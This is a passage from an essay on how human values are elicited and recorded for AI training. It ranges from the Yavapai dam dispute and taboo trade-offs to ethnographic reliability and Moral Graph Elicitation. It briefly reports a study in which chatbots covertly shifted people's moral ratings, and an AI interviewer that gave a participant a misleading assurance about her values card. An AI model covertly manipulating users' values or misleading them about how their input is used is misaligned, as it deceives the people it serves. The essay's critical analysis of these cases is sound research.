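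For 30 years the bureau's reports did not mention the Yavapai. A late-1960s environmental law eventually forced the bureau to consider them. In its first analysis, in 1976, it concluded that because the Yavapai had survived earlier forced removals, their culture had strong "survival elements" and would probably survive this one. The bureau later withdrew the report, and in 1978 it began the largest study in its history.

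New staff, including planners and sociologists, wanted the study to be rigorous and more democratic. They compared several plans on common scales. An economic analysis expressed the effects as prices, and an assessment of public values turned people's preferences into numbers through a series of trade-offs. A social analysis rated and weighted effects ranging from fewer floods to the removal of the Yavapai, then combined the results into one figure for each plan.

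The planners gave the land's significance to the Yavapai a large weight and cited the tribe's history to justify it. But many Yavapai objected to any rate of exchange between the land and benefits such as flood protection. "The land is our mother," one teenager said. "You don't sell your mother." Any finite weight implies such a rate. If removing the Yavapai counted as minus 500 and each unit of flood protection as plus 10, then 51 units would justify the dam, and doubling the weight would only raise the requirement to 101.

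Espeland explains this refusal with Raz's idea of a "constitutive" incommensurable. Raz imagined someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He argued that having such a companion depends partly on believing that money and companionship cannot be compared. A person who accepts the offer may be rational, but is incapable of that kind of companionship. In the same way, refusing to price the land was part of being Yavapai. Chang objects that incommensurability then depends on which social conventions people take part in. For someone trying to learn a group's values, though, that dependence is a reason to find out which comparisons its members accept before asking them to make any.

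The procedure also compared only future effects, so it could not account for a broken promise. President Theodore Roosevelt created the reservation in 1903 and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Orme dam and the Yavapai*, warned its residents, "Don't sell this land." One Yavapai man asked, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'"

When the Yavapai said their land was not for sale, the new planners assumed they wanted more money, according to *The Struggle for Water*, Dobbin's (1999) review of Espeland's later book. The assumption was plausible because people often reject a first offer to get a better one, but the residents did not try to raise the tentative offer of $33 million. According to We-Ko-Pa's *Fort McDowell Yavapai Nation History*, they voted 144 to 57 against selling in 1976. In 1981 nearly 100 of them, about a quarter of the community,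 walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 110°F (43°C).

No evidence could prove that the tribe would have refused every possible sum. The community was also not unanimous. Fifty-seven people voted to sell, although some of them may have done so only because they thought the dam was inevitable. The tribe received water and about $38 million in a later settlement, according to the Native American Rights Fund. It was evidently willing to accept money in a legal settlement even though it had refused to sell its home.

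The government abandoned the dam in November 1981. It chose to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a third elsewhere. Espeland thinks this compromise existed only because the law made the bureau draw up alternatives. The Yavapai therefore gained from a formal comparison, even though many of them thought it misrepresented what they stood to lose.

### What people mean by a sum of money

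Economists often use a method called contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price, such as the protection of a marsh. In *I struggled with this money business*, Clark, Burgess and Harrison (2000) spoke to people who had answered such a survey about a nature conservation scheme in the UK and asked them what their figures meant.

Respondents doubted their own answers. They had found it hard to understand the scheme and how much it might be worth. They could not value it separately from schemes in other parts of the country, and they felt that money could not express the value of nature. A clearer description might help respondents understand the scheme, and a list of all the schemes might help them value it separately. Neither would help someone who objects to valuing nature in money, but that person's figure is still averaged with everyone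 else's.

According to the environmental economists Lienhoop and MacMillan, people may also name a sum because giving feels good, bid strategically to influence the result, or answer in protest. A person who answers "nothing" may either not care about the marsh or think it is beyond price.

Suppose 60 of 100 people offer £10 for the marsh, 20 offer nothing because they don't care about it, and 20 offer nothing in protest. The average is £6 if analysts include the protesters and £7.50 if they leave them out. Analysts who include the protesters treat them as if they placed no value on the marsh, while analysts who apply the £7.50 average to the whole population assume the protesters would have answered like everyone else.

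Respondents who rejected the price were still willing to make a decision. They accepted that conservation involves hard economic choices, but disputed the claim that the survey was a democratic way to make them. They wanted an institution where local people could discuss such choices with scientists and policymakers.

Carson, Flores and Meade (2001) defend contingent valuation in *Contingent Valuation*, a review of the controversy, and conclude that careful survey design can resolve many of the alleged problems. Discussing a survey afterwards may also create doubts that people did not have when they answered it. Still, a confusing question is a different problem from an objection to pricing nature, and Clark and colleagues could tell them apart only by asking people.

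### Outrage at the comparison

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, tested how people react when someone puts a price on a sacred value, one that a community treats as too important to trade for ordinary goods. In one experiment, students from campus political groups judged five routine purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and nine "taboo" ones, including votes, body organs and the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, their outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones.

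Which purchases people considered taboo depended on their politics. None of the purchases annoyed libertarians much, while Marxists disliked even some of the routine ones. The analysis included only 12 libertarians and 14 Marxists, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain. But the differences suggest that a choice one annotator considers ordinary may seem indecent to another.

The questions also affected what students said afterwards. Tetlock and colleagues asked students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Among liberals, willingness averaged 4.35 when this question came before the list of purchases and 5.68 when it came after. Among conservatives, the averages were 4.48 and 5.46. The researchers suggest that thinking about a taboo trade can make people want to reaffirm their values, although the list may also have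 made the proposal seem like a more serious threat.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the "tragic" version, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. The story also said either that he found the decision easy and made it quickly, or that he found it hard and thought about it for a long time.

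| Average outrage at Robert (1 to 7) | Easy, quick decision | Hard, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a boy's life | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One boy's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert when he agonised over which of two lives to save, but worse of him when he agonised over whether to save a life or keep a sum of money. When he quickly chose to save Johnny rather than keep the money, outrage averaged 1.51. When he saved Johnny after long thought, it averaged about 3.4, an estimate calculated from the other averages by assuming groups of similar size. Johnny got the transplant in both cases, so the hesitation itself seems to have offended people.

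Annotators might judge a chatbot the same way. If a reply helped the Kenyan woman calculate what her brother's health was worth to her, they might mark it down even if its final advice was good. A model trained on their choices could learn to avoid weighing such things openly. This is only a guess, since the experiment concerned a fictional manager. Developers could test it by giving annotators two replies with the same advice but different reasoning.

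### The case for making people choose

A hospital that spends $1,000,000 on one transplant cannot spend it on anyone else, so its budget implies a price for what it gives up, even if nobody states one. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices may contradict what they say about sacred values. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade when someone describes it as routine or tragic. Robert's story would be easy to redescribe as tragic, because the equipment he could have bought might have saved other patients. A version that named one of them would have made it a choice between two lives.

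An economist could conclude that the sacred value was never absolute. The new description may instead have hidden what people had objected to. To investigate, an interviewer could show someone both descriptions and ask whether they concern the same decision and, if so, which judgment the person stands by.

People also find compromises between values that they cannot rank. In an example from Robbins (2016), someone who values both honesty and politeness and is commenting on a weak paper may talk mostly about its good parts and express a few doubts about the rest. Sending the brother part of the money may be a similar compromise. A comparison task can show which compromises people accept, but not that they have a general rate of exchange between the two values.

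An annotator who cannot rank the daughter's schooling against the brother's operation may still clearly prefer a reply that sets out both obligations to one that tells the woman what to do. Annotators can therefore sometimes compare replies even when the values at stake are incommensurable. The comparison is hardest when every reply takes a side.

Single scores also prevent a series of acceptable switches from leaving someone worse off. If the woman regards B as just as acceptable as both A+ and A, she may switch from A+ to B and then from B to A, which is worse than A+. Some philosophers answer that making a choice gives people a reason to stick to it, but a chatbot could apply that answer only if it knew what she had already chosen.

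A model that made no trade-offs between values would rank one reply above another only when the first was better on every value, so it would often be unable to choose. If scores on different values were unrelated, then with two values it could rank half of all pairs of replies, with five about 6%, and with ten 0.2%. Real scores often rise and fall together, which would let it rank more pairs, but a useful adviser would still have to make some trade-offs.

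### Recording more than A or B

Developers could offer annotators more answers without turning the task into an interview.

| Extra answer | What it suggests | What developers could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally good" | Indifference | Give the replies similar scores |
| "I need to know more" | Missing facts | Favour replies that ask for them |
| "Neither is better, but they are not equal" | A possible preferential gap | Favour replies that set out both values |
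| "Both are unacceptable" | A wish that neither reply meets | Ask for a third reply |
| "Nobody should compare these" | Rejection of the trade | Ask why, and report it separately |

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, let visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for either one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The last two options recorded responses that a forced choice would hide. But "both are bad" could mean that both answers contained errors or that both took the wrong moral approach, and a tie could mean either indifference or a preferential gap, a lack of preference that a slight improvement to one answer would not resolve.

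Giving annotators more buttons achieves little if developers discard the responses, as OpenAI did with ties when it trained InstructGPT. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators refuse to choose between the replies about the woman's savings, and 36 of the other 60 choose A. A developer who drops the refusals will record 60% support for A, the same as if 60 of all 100 had chosen A.

Annotators may not know whether two replies are equal or incommensurable. Developers could test this by slightly improving one reply and asking annotators to compare it with the other again, but one improvement is not enough. Suppose a person judges replies on a single scale and notices a difference only when it is more than 1 point. If B scores 0, A scores −0.6 and A+, an improved version of A, scores 0.6, they would prefer A+ to A but could not rank either against B. A further version that was noticeably better than A+ would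 score above 1.6, so they should prefer it to B. If they still could not rank the two, no single scale with that threshold would fit their answers. Even this would not prove incommensurability, because people may have a higher threshold when they compare very different things.

A model needs more than one number to represent a preferential gap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several alternatives, including rewards with a separate score for each value. Reply A might score 8 for the daughter's interests and 3 for the brother's, A+ might score 9 and 3, and B might score 3 and 8. The model could then rank A+ above A and leave both unranked against B. It could also tell the woman that the choice depends on how she weighs the two obligations.

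Annotators could also use the extra buttons to avoid difficult work. A developer could discourage this by asking for a one-sentence explanation of a random sample of all answers, including ordinary choices, so that refusing would not be quicker. The explanations would also help distinguish annotators who have no view about the woman's savings from those who think only she has the right to decide.

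## How far an ethnographic account can be trusted

The account of the two Urapmin moralities is based on one anthropologist's fieldwork among about 400 people. Another anthropologist might have recorded different conversations, or concluded that the Urapmin had a single morality that they often failed to live up to.

Suppose a fieldworker spends a year near the woman in western Kenya and reports that a good sister there never openly refuses her brother. The fieldworker may have expected relatives to be generous and noticed the cases that fit. People in the next village, where more of the residents earn wages, may behave differently. The people who had time to talk may have been older women, or friends of whoever vouched for the fieldworker. A sister who usually shouts at her brother may have been polite because a guest was in the room. Field notes usually stay private, so nobody else can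 count any open refusals that the fieldworker recorded but left out of the book.

A long stay reduces some of these errors, since few people can keep up a performance for a year. It does little to correct for the observer's own expectations. Sending a second observer is one way to check whether those expectations influenced the account.

### Two accounts of Tepoztlán

Robert Redfield did fieldwork in the Mexican village of Tepoztlán in 1926 and described a fairly isolated, homogeneous community with a traditional way of life. Oscar Lewis went there in the 1940s, expecting to supplement Redfield's work, and found much more tension and hostility. The historian George Stocking later published Redfield's side of their correspondence in *Ideal Types and Aging Glands* (Stocking and Redfield, 1989).

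Redfield suggested that the people he met had been welcoming and wanted to talk, or that the mood of the village had changed in 22 years. He also wondered whether the woman who collected Lewis's material on one family had too little experience of life outside her own town to understand what she saw. Lewis dismissed the idea that people in such communities are less frustrated as "sheer Rousseauian romanticism". In 1954 Lewis agreed that he had asked what made the villagers unhappy because he thought Redfield had already asked what made them happy.

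Each man's values also influenced his account. Redfield conceded that his book showed his admiration for the village's expressive life and its sense of what life is about. He pointed out that Lewis, who wanted the villagers to grow more food and replace magic with science, was making value judgments too.

Stocking calls this a classic case of disagreement over what was supposedly the same community, and he does not say which account is right. The evidence is hardly enough to decide, because the two studies differed in observer, questions and date. Two researchers asking the same questions in the same year could have separated these causes. Both accounts may also be largely accurate, since a village can have a rich ceremonial life and unhappy families.

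### Mead and Freeman in Samoa

Margaret Mead worked in American Samoa in 1925 and 1926. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she portrayed a society that was relaxed about sex between unmarried young people. Derek Freeman, who had also done research in Samoa, attacked this account in 1983. He later claimed that Mead had been misled by two young women who jokingly told her that they spent their nights with boys.

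Freeman's main evidence came from three interviews with one of the women, Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, who was 86 at the first interview in 1987. The interviews filled more than 140 handwritten pages, of which he published less than one. Shankman (2013), in *The “Fateful Hoaxing” of Margaret Mead*, examined the rest, in which Fa'apua'a said that Mead had not asked about her sexual conduct or that of adolescent girls, and that she had told Mead nothing about either. The anthropologist Martin Orans had already searched Mead's field materials and found no information about sex that came from Fa'apua'a. Mead also had data on 25 adolescent girls and counted more than 40% of them as sexually active.

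Freeman (2000) insisted that Mead's own account and Fa'apua'a's sworn testimony proved Orans wrong. Shankman concludes that there is no compelling evidence of a hoax. The historian Peter Hempenstall, in a published comment, agrees that Freeman's case was weak, partly because Fa'apua'a was recalling events from 60 years earlier. But he also considers Shankman too confident, because Shankman relied partly on condensed versions of Fa'apua'a's answers and was looking for evidence against Freeman. The Samoan anthropologist who conducted the second and third interviews continued to believe that Mead had been hoaxed.

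The comment by Malama Meleisea and Penelope Schoeffel of the National University of Samoa matters more for the study of values. They think Mead's data on girls' sexual experience were probably accurate, but that she was wrong to say Samoans approved of it. They also think Freeman was equally wrong to insist that people's behaviour matched the strict ideal. Both had assumed that Samoans' conduct matched their values, when Samoans could prize virginity and still have love affairs before marriage.

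Shankman and Orans could check these claims only because Mead's notes and Freeman's interviews had survived in archives. Many ethnographers destroy their notes or keep them private to protect the people they studied.

### The argument over fact-checking

Steven Lubet, a law professor, tried to verify statements in more than 50 ethnographies of city life. *Parsing Fact and Perception in Ethnography* (Lubet, 2021) reports factual problems in about half of the books. Ethnographers often repeated rumours and second-hand stories without distinguishing them from events they had seen. Lubet counted books with problems, so we can't tell from his figure what share of their statements were wrong or how serious the errors were.

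Some ethnographers reply that official records can be wrong too. The sociologist Stefan Timmermans argues that a critic can refute an ethnographer only by repeatedly observing the same setting. Lubet objects that almost nobody could meet this standard, partly because many books disguise where the research took place.

Pugh and Mosseri (2023), in *Trust-building vs. “just trust me”*, make a more substantial defence, arguing that some of ethnography's most useful facts are poorly suited to checking. In Pugh's research on American families, poor parents bought little for their children but often claimed to buy a lot, while affluent parents said they bought little but their children's bedrooms were full. Pugh's finding was this contradiction between what parents said and what they did, and a fact-checker who confronted them about it would have embarrassed them and perhaps changed their answers.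 Other statements matter because people believe them. When Russian men told another researcher that all men are unfaithful, their belief helped to explain the low standard they set for fathers, whether or not it was true.

Similarly, if the Kenyan woman believes that her brother paid her children's school fees, that belief explains why she feels indebted, even if her mother secretly supplied the money. But a reader needs to know whether the fieldworker saw the receipt or heard about the payment, and whether it was the woman or a neighbour who described it. Lubet asks for this distinction, which does not require treating her perception as less important than the receipt.

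Pugh and Mosseri's own example also depends on somebody having seen the bedrooms. A colleague could check that against dated notes without confronting a parent. Pugh and Mosseri object that a dishonest researcher could invent notes as easily as a book. They are right about fraud, but notes could still expose honest mistakes, such as a rumour that a later draft reports as an event. Outside checking also need not reduce an account to a single perspective. Pugh and Mosseri concede that Matthew Desmond's *Evicted* (2016), which used a fact-checker, conveyed many voices.

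### Measuring agreement between informants

Accurate notes do not show whether people in a community agree. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) devised a way to test this, and cited the disputes over Samoa and Tepoztlán as reasons for needing one. Their cultural consensus model uses several people's answers to the same questions to estimate how much each person knows about the shared culture and what the culturally correct answers are, without an answer key.

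The model assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everybody, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Each person either knows an answer or guesses. If two people both know it, their answers match. If at least one is guessing, they match by chance, half the time for yes-or-no questions. With D for the share of answers that a person knows, and L for the number of possible answers to each question:

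P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L

For yes-or-no questions, D₁D₂ is therefore twice the share of matching answers, minus one.

Suppose a researcher asks three women in western Kenya 50 yes-or-no questions about what people there expect of a sister.

| Pair | Matching answers | Share | D₁D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinyi and Beatrice | 43 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Akinyi and Consolata | 34 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Beatrice and Consolata | 33 | 0.66 | 0.32 |

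Multiplying Akinyi's two products and dividing by the third gives the square of her score: 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81. Her score is therefore 0.9. Beatrice's is 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and Consolata's is 0.36 / 0.9 = 0.4. Allowing for lucky guesses, they should answer 95%, 90% and 70% of questions correctly.

The researcher can now weight their answers. If Akinyi and Beatrice say that a sister may refuse a loan for a business and Consolata says she may not, the odds favour "may" by about 73 to 1. If Akinyi says "may" and the other two say "may not", a simple vote would go two to one against her, but the model gives nearly even odds, 21 to 19 against.

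Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The scores it estimated without an answer key correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and it recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It got the other one wrong because most students thought an actor called Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. The method finds what people agree on, which is what a researcher studying a culture's beliefs usually wants, but those shared beliefs may be false.

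An ethnographic account needs few informants when they know the subject well. If informants know 70% of the answers on average, nine are enough to determine the answers to 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence. This calculation fails if the informants copied one another or all belong to an unusual group.

Researchers can also use the model to detect when no shared set of answers exists. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few influences behind a pattern of agreement. If people are drawing on one body of knowledge, a single factor should explain far more of the agreement than any other, and everyone should score positively on it. Weller asked people in a Guatemalan town to classify 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicine.

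| | Contagion | Hot or cold medicine |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 24 | 23 |
| Variation explained by the first factor | 69% | 23% |
| Variation explained by the second factor | 8% | 20% |
| Negative scores on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two people | 0.69 | 0.13 |

People clearly shared beliefs about contagion but not about hot and cold, although many writers had treated hot-cold beliefs as common across Latin America. The team also checked whether the 12 people with positive scores formed a subculture, and found no consensus among them either. An ethnographer who relied on one confident healer could have recorded an elaborate hot-cold system and attributed it to the whole town.

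Three informants are too few for this test, because three equations can usually be solved for three unknowns whether or not the model is right. Researchers also disagree about how to judge the fit with larger groups. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes an alternative to comparing the first two factors.

Values raise a further difficulty, because the model counts disagreement as ignorance. Consolata may know what people expect of a sister and reject it. If she answers with her own opinion, her low score will make her look badly informed. Interviewers therefore have to ask what people there think and, separately, what she thinks. Romney and colleagues themselves say that preference data need a different kind of model. AI developers could still use the method to see whether annotators share a standard, but they would need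 several annotators to judge each pair, and they usually pay for only one.

### Two methods in New Mexico

Clyde Kluckhohn's Harvard project used both fieldwork and a questionnaire to study the same five communities. Parsons and Vogt (1962) report in *Clyde Kay Maben Kluckhohn 1905-1960* that 37 people took part in the fieldwork between 1949 and 1953.

Kluckhohn already knew how slow such work could be. He had met Navaho neighbours at 17, while recovering from an illness on a ranch, and he spoke fluent Navaho. When he began a systematic study of the Navaho at Ramah in 1936, he planned to spend two summers on it, and advisers assured him their culture was already well known. He finished a draft in 1938, took it back to check, and decided he had not mastered even the basic patterns. He kept returning until he died in 1960, and never completed the full monograph his colleagues wanted.

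Florence Kluckhohn, who was married to Clyde, and Fred Strodtbeck wrote the questionnaire. It described about 20 everyday situations, covering how people should relate to one another, to time, to nature and to work. Respondents ranked possible responses to each situation. One situation concerned how a community should plan a new well, and the options were to leave the decision to respected leaders, talk until nearly everyone agreed, or vote. Roughly 20 adults in each community answered.

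The fieldworkers produced many papers and books on subjects such as kinship, religion and politics, but no common measure of values. With the questionnaire, researchers could compare groups directly. Texans, for example, tended to favour getting things done, while Spanish-Americans favoured having more room to enjoy things as they came. Later researchers gave the same questions to other groups.

The drawback was that everyone had to answer in terms the researchers had chosen. A Navaho respondent could rank three ways of planning a well but could not explain who had a right to speak at the meeting, or object that the well should not be there. The samples were also too small to provide one of the main advantages of a survey, a precise estimate of how common a view is. If 12 of 20 people preferred a vote, the share in a large community could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

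Florence Kluckhohn and Strodtbeck used existing knowledge of the communities to predict the rankings before they analysed the answers, and this was the most useful part of the design. A failed prediction could expose a mistake in the ethnography or a badly worded question. The test was not fully independent because the same researchers had helped to decide what to ask.

### Where surveys do better

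With a random sample of 1,000 people, the New Mexico researchers could have estimated a 60% preference for voting to within about 3 percentage points. Fieldwork with 12 families cannot give such an estimate. Ethnographers often write about "the Balinese" or "the Samoans" as a whole. A survey would have to report a percentage, which at least shows that some people disagreed.

Surveys also make it easier to compare groups, if the question means the same thing in each. A researcher can ask women in two counties whether a sister should lend money for a business, and estimate how much their answers differ. If a different ethnographer studied each county, the two would probably notice different things, and a reader could not be sure whether their accounts differed because of the people or the observers.

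Surveys are also much easier to repeat than fieldwork. Nobody can repeat Mead's months in Samoa in 1925, but another team can ask a new sample the same survey questions. Individual answers may be unstable, but the team can measure how unstable they are. If Redfield and Lewis had both asked the same survey questions, they could at least have ruled out a change of questions as the reason they disagreed.

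These strengths depend on how researchers choose the sample. Most preference datasets for AI come from people who signed up for online work, so collecting more of their answers would not show how common a value is in western Kenya.

### Speaking for other people

When an interviewer visited her in 1987, Fa'apua'a did not know that Mead had been an anthropologist or had written a famous book about Samoan girls. The book was in English, which Fa'apua'a said she did not read. Other people had argued about her society in books and universities for about 60 years without her knowledge.

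Schmer-Galunder argues that anthropologists developed their most influential concepts largely in the service of colonial administrations. They classified peoples and translated their practices into terms that outside authorities could use, often imposing categories that those peoples had no part in creating. She thinks AI developers now make similar mistakes and are less aware of them than anthropologists have become over the past century. She proposes giving affected communities more authority over how others interpret their lives.

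The Samoan dispute shows why it can be difficult to rely on a community's judgement of an account of itself. Meleisea and Schoeffel report that Samoans who know about the controversy are much more likely to prefer Freeman's account. They find this understandable because Westerners had promoted romantic images of Polynesian sexuality since the eighteenth century, and Samoans had long associated the virginity of unmarried girls with family honour. But several Samoan leaders and intellectuals endorsed the story of the hoax, for which the evidence is poor. Communities have good reason to demand a say in how outsiders describe them, yet their most powerful members may prefer to leave some things out. In western Kenya, a council of elders and a meeting of married women might give very different accounts of what a sister owes her brother.

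### From what people value to what a machine should do

Kluckhohn thought researchers could describe values as objectively as other cultural facts. In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization* (Kluckhohn, 1958), he advised them to note what people say and do, what they leave unsaid and what they avoid doing. He thought science could contribute to questions of value, but wrote that science alone "will not 'solve' the problems of value".

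Suppose that fieldwork, interviews and a large survey all show that 90% of people in the woman's county think a sister should send her brother something. Concluding that a chatbot should tell her to send it would still require a further premise, such as that a chatbot should encourage people to meet local expectations. A developer might instead want the chatbot to follow her own considered values, which may be those of the other 10%, or to protect her from an expectation that falls more heavily on sisters than on brothers. Researchers can find out how many people support each of these principles, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give those opinions.

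Evidence can still change a person's decision because, as Kluckhohn pointed out, science can show how well a course of action serves a given end. If a fieldworker found that women who openly refuse their brothers get no help when they fall ill, a woman deciding whether to refuse her brother would want to know that, whatever she thinks she owes him.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike, whom Kluckhohn quotes, argued that judgments of value are factual judgments about what satisfies or annoys sentient beings. Even on that view, somebody has to decide whose satisfactions count, how much and when. Developers make such a decision when they train a chatbot to maximise a reward score based on annotators' comparisons of replies. The comparisons show which replies the annotators chose, but the developers decide that the chatbot should act on those choices.

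## Turning interviews and field accounts into training material

Developers can give a chatbot the text of interviews and field notes, either in its training data or in its prompt (the instructions and background it reads before answering). They can also condense the text into rules, or use it to score the chatbot's answers, as a reward model does.

The woman in western Kenya told her imaginary interviewer that a business loan to her brother would make her "his bank". Training a model on the transcript would preserve this reason in her own words. If a developer shortened it to the rule "Do not suggest written loans between siblings", a chatbot following that rule would give bad advice to a woman whose brother had asked for a contract because he was too proud to accept a gift. Giving a low score to each reply that proposed a loan would preserve even less of what she said.

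### Moral graphs

Moral Graph Elicitation is one of the most developed attempts to turn interviews into training material for models. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes the method and a trial of it that OpenAI helped fund. The paper adapts the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as the criteria, other than merely instrumental ones, that people use to make choices. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to be intimate enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

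The method has four steps:

1. A participant picks a question that a user might ask a chatbot and tells an AI interviewer, built on GPT-4, what the chatbot should consider. If the participant answers with a slogan or a rule, the interviewer can ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant last lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
2. The model condenses the conversation into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. If it finds an existing card that seems to express the same value, it shows the participant that card instead and asks how well it fits.
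3. The participant reads three stories by GPT-4 about people who move from one card's value to another's, and says whether each person became wiser. A value counts as wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the earlier one or balances it with something else that matters.
4. When most participants who judge a story agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second and label it with the context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The cards and arrows form the moral graph.

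The Kenyan woman's card might be called "Family Without Debts" and list "requests that would turn a brother into a customer". The card would record her reason and what she means by a loan, but not how much she would give up for her brother or what she does when he calls.

Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to find the best value for a context. Suppose participants judge "Give what you can spare" wiser than three other cards, and "Help without keeping score" wiser than "Give what you can spare". Each card starts with 1 point and, at PageRank's usual setting, passes on 85% of its score to the card judged wiser. "Give what you can spare" gets 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55. "Help without keeping score" gets 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02 and ranks first, although it beat only one card directly.

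An uncommon insight can therefore rank highest, but a single arrow can decide the result. In the trial, 500 participants judging three stories each would have made 1,500 judgments. The graph had 100 arrows, so each rests on an average of at most 15 judgments.

### The trial with 500 Americans

The participants were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. They could choose a question from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son would not do his homework, or someone asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, and the typical participant finished in 15 minutes. After the researchers merged duplicates, 85 cards remained.

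Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process and 75.2% gained respect for other participants. They also ran two comparison groups on Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements. The moral graph got better ratings than Pol.is on every question the researchers considered relevant.

The paper describes another result in two ways. In the main text, participants saw their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% considered their card's position fair. An appendix gives the same figure as the share who endorsed the wiser value over their own. The appendix's claim is stronger, since people can accept the result of a fair vote without changing their minds.

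The researchers also checked whether values from one question would apply to another. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards written for their own question as wise to apply to it, and 38.3% of the cards written for the other two questions. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. It may also mean that the cards had lost so much context that advice about homework seemed as suitable for a question about abortion as advice written for that question. But participants saw only cards that resembled their own, so they may never have seen the least suitable ones.

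The evidence that the graph brings out expertise comes from one card, "Informed Autonomy." It was the most common value among the sixty participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, appearing in 22% of their conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, the card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

### What one card left out

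A published transcript shows how much of an interview can be lost when it is turned into a card. The participant began by writing that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When asked about her own life, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but that she had since matured in her faith.

The model produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which told ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant agreed only "as long as the person is a Christian", because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their religion would violate her own. The interviewer answered that the card would not guide conversations with all users. When she refused again, the interviewer asked her to think only about her own conversations with ChatGPT. She finally accepted the card "but only with fellow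 Christians", and the transcript shows no change to the card's wording.

The interviewer's assurance was misleading. The goal was a single model that would work for both Republicans and Democrats, according to *OpenAI x DFT*, a 2023 report on the trial from the Meaning Alignment Institute, which developed the method.

Some of the loss was intentional. Klingefjord and colleagues regard "abortion is murder" as an ideological statement and look for a more personal value behind it, which may help opponents find common ground. But this participant also said that the unborn baby has a soul and feels pain. Her objection depends on these beliefs, much as judgments about the widow's diet in Bhubaneswar depended on beliefs about her husband's spirit. Under the card that won in its part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith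 and her conscience. A model given only these two cards could not predict that the participant would still object if the girl could have an abortion in good conscience.

### Stories written by the model

The arrows depend on the stories GPT-4 wrote as well as on participants' judgments. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realises that the real aim was personal growth, and that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline.

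It would be easy to write a story in the other direction, in which a parent who encouraged curiosity notices that the child started ten projects and finished none, and concludes that curiosity needs discipline to lead anywhere. If participants approved of both stories, the arrow would mostly reflect which one GPT-4 wrote. Developers could test this by randomly assigning participants to read one version or the other. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway participants, and suggest eventually using real accounts of people whose values changed.

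There is some reason to worry about AI influence on moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed chatbots to shift people's ratings of immoral acts in conversations of about five minutes, without revealing that aim. GPT-4 had no such instruction in the moral graph trial, but its stories argued for one side.

### After the trial

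Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model to later work. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised an open dataset, a trained model and an academic paper within four to six months, and planned to have crowd workers evaluate the model. The project's final report contains no results.

In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model that marks which parts of an answer each value inspired. Its developers had an AI system work out what to pay attention to in each of a set of sensitive questions and write answers accordingly. They trained the model on these synthetic conversations, partly with direct preference optimization. The model's documentation does not mention the 500 Americans' graph or any comparison with a model trained on people's preferences, and it says there is no accompanying paper. The project seems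 to have kept the idea of listing what to pay attention to but replaced the interviews with AI-generated text.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, place the approach in a wider family they call "thick models of value". These models give values an explicit structure, so that a system can tell values from cravings or passing fashions and apply those values to new cases. The paper argues that preference rankings lack this structure and that plain text, such as a written constitution, does not reliably provide it. It also describes thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

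### Value profiles

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use one language model, the encoder, to turn some of a person's past ratings into a value profile, a short description of values that might explain those ratings. A second model, the decoder, uses the profile to predict how that person will rate a new item. The researchers trained only the decoder, partly because training the encoder might have led it to write profiles that the decoder could use but people couldn't understand.

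To compare profiles with other descriptions of a person, they measured "usable information", the amount by which a description improves the decoder's predictions:

usable information = average loss without the description − average loss with it

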